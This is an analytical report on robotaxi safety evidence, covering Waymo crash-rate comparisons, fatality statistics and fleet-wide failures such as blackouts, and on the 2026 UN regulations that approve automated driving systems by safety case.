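*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, addressed the reporting problem by removing robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes. The researchers read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

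That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, with a rough interval of 59% to 75% on the same assumptions as before. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. That is plausible, because Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction there in crashes with injuries, which leave less room for judgement about whether they count.

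The judgement calls are a weak point. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model make similar calls on the federal reports. Of the crashes whose reports named a police agency, the model labelled 47% as not reportable, almost always because the company's description didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers may have missed crashes for the same reason. But even if they missed as many Waymo crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 36% below the human rate.

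Neither study covers freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's cars now use freeways, but the company says it doesn't yet have enough miles there for a comparison.

### All crashes or only those the car causes

Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. This is the right count for estimating how many crashes would happen if Waymo's cars replaced human drivers, but it is a poor measure of how often the software causes a crash, because it includes crashes in which the Waymo car did nothing wrong.

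Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Counting only at-fault crashes would leave out most of those in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo, and would make Waymo look even better.

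It might also hide a real problem, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind while the law blames the other driver. Jang found no sign that unusual stopping leads to rear-end crashes, since driverless cars were standing still in 52% of them and human-driven cars in 65%. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so this comparison can't rule out needless braking as a cause. The 40% reduction is more reassuring, because if needless braking were common enough to matter much, Waymo's cars would probably be hit from behind more often than other cars.

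Fault is also hard to establish from reports that the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but Jang's language model, given only the written descriptions, classified seven of them that way. Insurance claims are a better source, because an insurer has to decide who pays. A study led by Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

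### Empty cars and a low bar

Robotaxis often drive empty, so some of their crashes involve a car with no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Above a certain severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap, although this comparison is based on just 80 crashes with passengers on board.

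Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, as did crashes with injuries. This answers most of the objection well. Waymo also counts injuries to anyone involved, and injury crashes with pedestrians, who can be hurt even by an empty car, fell by 93%.

Others object to the comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low". UN Regulation No. 157 uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. Nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate directly, because the number of miles they drive is unknown. To illustrate with an invented figure, if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes in a negligible share of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 1.9 per million miles,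 and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. Swiss Re's study used a different, stricter benchmark, drivers of recent cars, and the reductions in claims barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued in January that the question was open and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes anyway. The question is still open for deaths, but evidence published since then makes that position hard to defend for injury crashes on city streets, at least for Waymo.

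### Deaths and the rule of three

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and prove little. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile and independently of each other, the chance of none in n miles is

e^(−r × n).

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives r × n = −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3, and so

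r = 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, when the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. Test fleets of the time had no prospect of driving that far soon, and the figure became a standard argument that road miles alone could not prove such cars safe.

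The requirement has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives a requirement of 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, by the non-profit National Safety Council, gives a rate of 1.12 for the half-year, or 268 million miles.

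When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years at that pace without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now drives four million miles a week, so it can cover the 275 million miles needed in 16 months. Its total was just short of 275 million at the end of June 2026 and, if the fleet kept up its pace, had reached about 360 million by early December.

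Distance is therefore no longer the obstacle it was, but the rule applies only to a record without deaths, and each death raises the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 705 million |

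Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. It includes them in its category of serious injury or worse, which contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal (unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another). With even one death, 360 million miles would be too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to get such a result.

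Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. A fleet 80% safer than average would average about one death per 431 million miles, and would have roughly a 25% chance of failing at that distance through bad luck. The national rate is also a crude benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

### What an average over 271 million miles conceals

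Waymo combines all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. It points out that splitting the miles by software version would make the results less certain, and that researchers routinely combine data from different manufacturers when they study features such as emergency braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for assessing whether the fleet has prevented crashes so far, but less helpful for judging the current software.

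If a software release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and stayed in use for eight weeks at four million miles a week, it would cause about 21 extra injury crashes. Waymo's combined record would still show an injury crash rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 82% before. Figures for those eight weeks alone would show the change clearly, with 43 injury crashes instead of about 21. Waymo had covered just over 220 million miles up to March (Waymo, 2026). At four million miles a week, it adds about 50 million each quarter, which is enough to publish a meaningful quarterly rate for injury crashes, but not for serious injuries, which are still too rare. No crash rate would have caught the release that sent cars past stopped school buses, because Waymo linked no collisions to it.

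Shared failures are a different problem, because for them miles are the wrong unit. The rule of three assumes that every mile is a separate trial. A thousand cars in one blackout, all running the same software and all calling the same remote staff, are closer to a single trial. What counts is how many blackouts the fleet has been through. If it had coped with ten and failed in none, the highest failure rate p compatible with that record would satisfy

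(1 − p)^10 = 0.05,

which gives 26%. Millions of uneventful miles between the blackouts don't lower that figure. For a major earthquake in a city full of robotaxis, the number of trials so far is zero.

A fleet can therefore prevent many injuries over a year and still fail badly one evening. If 1,000 cars drove 50 million miles a year at Waymo's injury rate, they would have about 34 injury crashes, compared with 189 for human drivers. Suppose a power cut then left 500 of the cars standing in junctions and traffic lanes for half an hour. The crash record would stay the same unless someone hit them, and even three resulting injury crashes would only lower the year's reduction from 82% to 81%. In either case, the record would not include a patient whose ambulance was stuck behind the cars.

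Over the year, this fleet probably still prevents far more harm than it causes. But its crash rate doesn't help the city anticipate the blackout or prepare for the next one. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

Waymo replies that its figures do include the danger of stopping unexpectedly, since they count every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. However, they leave out crashes in which the Waymo car isn't touched, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, because police data on them don't include untouched vehicles either, but it also makes the figures less informative about the danger of stops.

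### Measuring stops and mistakes directly

Several other measures could fill these gaps, and each has its own weakness.

The oldest measure is the number of disengagements, meaning the times a test driver takes over from the system or the system hands back control. Companies can count disengagements long before they have enough crashes to compare, but they can also improve the figure by testing on easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. Uber expected its operators in Tempe to step in only when a collision was imminent, which would have kept the count low. The measure also stops working when it would be most useful, once cars have no driver to take over.

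For driverless cars, the nearest equivalent is how often they perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). A low rate is a good sign only if the cars detect their own problems. Nothing triggered an MRM in the cars that passed school buses, so they would have scored perfectly. A very cautious fleet would score badly, even if it stopped only in safe places. Counting every stop that obstructs traffic for longer than, say, two minutes would be more useful, however the software classifies it. Waymo counted such stops for the San Francisco blackout.

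The time it takes to clear a stopped car is closer to what other road users experience, but averages hide the worst days here too. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, and its stops normally block traffic for 750 minutes per million miles. A blackout like San Francisco's then adds 1,593 stops, each lasting an assumed ten minutes. That is almost 16,000 minutes in one evening, but only 80 minutes per million miles over the year, an 11% increase that could easily be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. The slowest clearance times and the largest number of cars stopped at once would show the blackout's effect immediately.

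Near misses, such as sudden braking to avoid a pedestrian, are common, so engineers can detect a change in their rate sooner than a change in the rate of crashes. Detecting a 10% increase takes about 400 events, because chance typically moves a count of 400 by about 20, and a 10% increase moves it by 40. If Waymo's fleet had 100 near misses per million miles, an invented rate, it would record 400 in a week. Recording 400 injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles, would take almost three years.

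It is hard to know whether fewer near misses lead to fewer injuries. The car's sensors record the events, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record a near miss with that pedestrian. Passing a school bus while the children happen to be on the pavement doesn't look like a near miss. Engineers would have to define such events by the rule the car broke and check them against an independent source, as the school district in Austin did with the cameras on its buses.

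IIHS wants a national system in which every company reports its miles as well as its crashes, partly because people can't keep reading thousands of crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow. Such a system would extend the comparison to Waymo's competitors. It would cover blocked roads only if companies also had to report the times and places of long stops. The UN regulations of 2026 also impose reporting duties.

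## The 2026 UN regulations: approval by safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADSs). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 contain largely the same technical requirements but have different legal effects. Both rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UN Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of Level 3 system and prescribes details such as a ten-second wait before a stop. The new regulations cover systems from motorway features to driverless lorries and prescribe far fewer such details.

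### Two agreements with different effects

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which a national authority approves a vehicle type and the other parties recognise the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation applies to passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and to light four-wheelers in categories L6 and L7. A manufacturers' association said in March that none of its members yet made an automated vehicle in either of those two light categories. CTV News reports that the new framework leaves out assisted driving.

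GTR No. 26 was made under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the GTR's scope as categories 1 and 2, meaning passenger and goods vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), after a vote in favour each party should start a process to bring all or part of the GTR into national law. A party that finds it can't do so gives its reasons in writing.

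The vote established the GTR, but UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework was expected to take effect after about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives that month. Individual parties can still opt out.

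| | Agreement | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Both | Will apply Regulation No. 185 unless it opts out; already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles |
| Japan | Both | Will apply Regulation No. 185 unless it opts out; co-chaired the drafting group |
| China | 1998 only | Has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027 |
| United States | 1998 only | Is revising voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027 |

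China's industry ministry told Beijing Daily (2026) that the Chinese standard covers the core of the GTR. The Chinese standard adds more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and a standard set of test scenarios.

The GTR fits the US system least well, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, supported the GTR but argued that US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable. It suggested putting the procedural parts into a separate kind of regulation.

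### Ordinary traffic, danger and faults

The regulations require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and to be free of unreasonable risk. They divide driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. In a nominal situation, traffic behaves foreseeably and the ADS and the vehicle both work. In a critical situation, a collision is imminent, for example because another car has cut in. In a failure situation, part of the ADS or the vehicle has stopped working.

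Much of the detail is in a guidance document that adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so the first applicants under Regulation No. 185 could be working from a draft.

Under the text NHTSA published in January 2026, the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that no driver or machine can meet an absolute ban on causing collisions, since sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. It added that traffic rules often call for judgement. SAE International proposed guidance that would make the ban more workable. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer whose car crashes during approval testing would have to find the root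 cause and, if the ADS contributed, show that it had dealt with the problem before approval.

(The regulations also have to settle who counts as a road user. In May an expert from an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians.)

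After a collision, the January text would require the car to stay stopped until a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco had detected a collision and stopped. Under this rule it should have stayed there, regardless of where its software located the impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that in many parts of the US an officer may take a long time to arrive. A long wait is a serious drawback on a fast road, and the car may well need a way to get permission sooner.

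### Handing over, stopping and getting in the way

The regulations distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. Before the ADS hands over control, the user must be "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. Proposed guidance lists the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instrument display as relevant areas. Under this guidance, looking at only one of them may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. A driver might therefore count as suitably engaged without checking a mirror, as under UN Regulation No. 157.

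In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed changes, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The ADS would give up control gradually and could take it back if the car became unsafe. If the user was still not engaged when the available time ran out, the ADS would end the handover and stop the car. Another change concerns features without a fallback user. Their makers could misread the current wording as requiring a handover to begin whenever the person in the car requests one, even if that person isn't fit to drive. The group also noted that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins. The older regulation defines this much more clearly.

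Fallback ends in a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the minimal risk condition (MRC). The name no longer implies that the remaining risk is minimal, a claim Koopman criticised after the Cruise crash. The regulations specify when the car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or what the result should look like, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. When a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe, legal place, SAE International notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The drafters removed a passage on how fallback might differ between the two kinds because they had not fully explored the question.

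A car must also not disrupt traffic unreasonably. Under British guidance, it may still make others slow down, for example when it joins a motorway from a slip road or waits to turn across oncoming traffic. Blocking a junction for 40 minutes would presumably break the rule. A three-minute wait at a dark traffic signal is harder to judge, because one such wait does little harm but several hundred at once can block an ambulance. The guidance gives examples but no time limit, so manufacturers and authorities will have to decide how much delay is tolerable. They would also have to consider the fleet as a whole to prevent a repeat of what happened in San Francisco.

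### How authorities judge compliance

An authority first examines the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. UN News reports that this system must cover the whole life of the ADS and that auditors check it. An auditor might ask what happens when engineers change how the software predicts other vehicles' intentions. At Waymo in August 2025, such a change made cars set off too early beside school buses. Under a good safety management system, engineers would identify every safety claim that depends on those predictions and retest each one before release.

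The manufacturer then has to test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulation is credible. If the simulated car stops from 110 km/h in 160 metres and the real one needs 175, for example, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference before using the same simulation to predict stops in the wet. The January text even covered the qualifications of individual staff who run the simulations, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered far too prescriptive. But strictness is justified here, because a single error in a simulator can spoil thousands of results.

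Authorities also need to know whether the tests covered enough. The European Commission proposed assessing coverage by the driving environment, the behaviours required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but accepted that none of these can establish coverage on its own. For tests of the fallback response, it removed references to statistical methods from the guidance and encouraged manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. For tests with members of the public, it would still encourage manufacturers to calculate how many participants they need, and it states that engineers alone are not a representative group.

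The safety case brings this evidence together. After assessing the case, the authority can run its own confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios from the ODD, the system description and the claims in the case. The tests may be run in simulation and may go to the edge of the ODD or beyond. For example, a tester could send a system designed for fair weather into artificial fog to see whether it detects the fog. Confirmatory tests are a good way to find out that a car doesn't work as its maker described, but a few dozen of them can't show that a failure is rare.

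Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring them. According to Consumer Reports' (2026) summary of the draft, the manufacturer must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports and periodically describe broader trends. The cars must also store safety-relevant data.

In October, the European Commission presented research on warning signs that could appear in such data before anybody gets hurt. The research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash in 88% of pairs, and time to collision did so in 83%. Such measures are useful for comparing one month with the next, but crashes are so rare that most of the moments they flagged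 would be harmless.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose the maker of the commuter's Level 4 car wants to claim that the car reaches an acceptable state after losing its main computer. The claim must specify a context, because the HORIBA MIRA (2023) risk framework, like most, requires a level of performance that is acceptable "in the context of use". Here that is a motorway in fair weather at up to 110 km/h. An acceptable state is one in which the car has stopped on the hard shoulder, or in its lane if no shoulder is free, with its hazard lights on and help on the way. The car must have stopped without hitting anything and without braking violently, since HORIBA MIRA counts hard braking among the ways a vehicle can hurt its passengers.

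The University of York publishes argument patterns that engineers can adapt to their own system. A simple pattern divides the claim into steps that must be sufficient together.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The other units notice the loss within 0.1 seconds | Bench tests that stop the computer at every point in its schedule |
| The fallback computer has a usable path ready | Simulated failures at random moments in recorded traffic |
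| The fallback keeps the power, sensors, steering and brakes it needs | Analysis of the wiring; tests that cut each power supply in turn |
| The car follows the path to a gentle stop without hitting anything | Track tests, and simulations checked against them |
| Others can see the stopped car, and help arrives soon | Tests of the hazard lights without the main computer; the recovery crews' records |

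How much evidence is enough depends on how often the computer fails. Take the rate in Drago and colleagues' model, once in 100,000 hours, and suppose that the whole response should fail no more than once in 100 million hours of driving. The response may then fail in one of every 1,000 computer failures, because

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000.

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests of the complete sequence without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. Testing the five sub-claims separately takes more tests. If they share the allowed failure rate equally, each may fail once in 5,000 times and needs 15,000 tests without a failure. Nobody will run that many on a track, so most of the evidence would have to come from bench tests and simulations.

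The tests stop the main computer and leave everything else intact, but on a real motorway a voltage surge that destroys the main computer may also destroy the fallback computer. Cutting each power supply in turn would not reveal this, because it never damages both computers at once. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium noted in 2019 that if both computers fail, the car can't reach an MRC and just stops in its path.

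If 1% of computer failures have such a shared cause, the response fails in at least 10 of every 1,000 computer failures, ten times the allowed number. Another million tests of the computer failing on its own would not change this. The manufacturer has to separate the two computers better and test them with real surges, or show that shared causes are much rarer than 1%. It could also argue that a blind stop in a motorway lane is acceptable, but that would be hard to justify.

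An assessor who only checked that each row of the table had some evidence beside it would approve this safety case. The car would also pass a standard test in which somebody unplugs the main computer and checks that the car pulls over. The written argument has one advantage over that test, because an attentive reader can see which assumption to challenge.

### Few limits and a lot of trust

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as an alternative to a single clear performance limit. Consumer advocates and carmakers have both criticized this approach, for nearly opposite reasons.

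Consumer Reports considers the comparison with a careful driver insufficient without objective criteria. It worries more that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review, particularly in the US, where the manufacturer would be judging its own argument. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, also wants third-party reviews, as well as regular updates and public summaries. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agrees that the careful-driver benchmark isn't measurable, but doubts that reviewers would help, because their judgments would also be subjective. It also complains that the text never defines "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could face endless demands for more tests.

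A second reader can be useful without being objective, though the Alliance's point about subjectivity is fair. A team that has spent two years on its own design tends to miss problems like the surge in the example, which an outsider might ask about immediately. Review helps less if the reviewer depends on the manufacturer for future work or sees only the parts of the safety case that the manufacturer chooses to disclose.

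The assessments also do not cover everything the regulations require. In September the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no corresponding assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. In comments on a draft EU act, ETSC said an audit is not enough to verify that a car crossing a border follows the other country's traffic rules, and called for tests on that country's roads.

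The advantage of fixed tests is that everybody can see whether a car passed. UN Regulation No. 157 has a formula for the cut-ins in which a car must avoid a collision, and well-written documentation can't change the result. But a manufacturer that knows the test can tune the car to it, and a short list of tests covers few rare events. Waymo's faulty software, for example, would probably have passed a test in which a car has to stop for a school bus, since the cars did slow or stop at first.

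Safety cases have a similar problem. NCC Group, a security consultancy, warns that goal-based rules can be reduced to "simple, shallow metrics", so that "safe enough" means whatever is easiest to measure. For robotaxis, that would probably be the crash rate, which is little help in judging how a fleet copes with a blackout.

Combining fixed tests with a safety case seems better than choosing between them. The tests can set a minimum that every system must meet, whatever its safety case argues, and the safety case can cover what the tests leave out. China's standard does something similar with its common scenarios. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly favoured one such minimum, a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% favoured it somewhat. The combined approach would still depend on authorities having enough skilled staff to read a safety case critically,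 and many authorities in smaller countries may not.

That reading is harder when an ADS uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, as some now do. Japan has pointed out that it is difficult to see why such a model made a decision, or to find the root cause after a crash. The example's sub-claims about separate computers would still make sense for such a car, but a sub-claim that its software ranks the school-bus rule above the rule against blocking other vehicles would not, because the model may contain no such ranking to inspect. Japan has proposed working out which requirements need to change.

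### Unsafe stops and remote assistance

Manufacturers must report an ADS that fails to reach an MRC when it needs to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a gap in this requirement that SAE International pointed out in April 2026. Manufacturers don't have to report a car that reaches an MRC but comes into conflict with other traffic on the way or stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define.

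A car that always stops in the fast lane could therefore have a perfect record in this category. Bryant Walker Smith's objection that the old definition of the MRC was too lenient now also applies to the statistics. If the roughly 100 robotaxis in Wuhan had each reached an MRC, their stops would not have been reportable in this category, although the collisions behind the stopped cars might have been reportable in another.

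Other thresholds may produce too many reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the January text would require a report of an injury if someone bought a bandage at a pharmacy, and of a minor bump if it damaged a sensor and the car needed a tow. Authorities could thus receive a report about a scraped bumper in a car park but not about an hour-long stop on a motorway. Recording the place and duration of every unplanned stop would be simpler, because the car has data on both. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the miles driven and whether remote staff were involved.

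Remote assistance is the largest omission. In May the drafting group listed it first, along with connectivity, among the matters that the original versions did not address. A manufacturer can still discuss its remote staff in the safety case, and a good assessor would ask what happens when all of them are busy. But the regulations contain no specific requirement for the situation in which Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions.

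The UK returned to the subject in October with a paper that distinguishes four kinds of remote support. Remote staff can disable a feature, observe a fleet, give a car information while it drives itself, or drive it themselves. The paper suggests agreeing on definitions first and then perhaps adding requirements for how an ADS must behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such requirements would cover both overloaded assistants, as in San Francisco, and a lost link like the one reported in Wuhan. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029.
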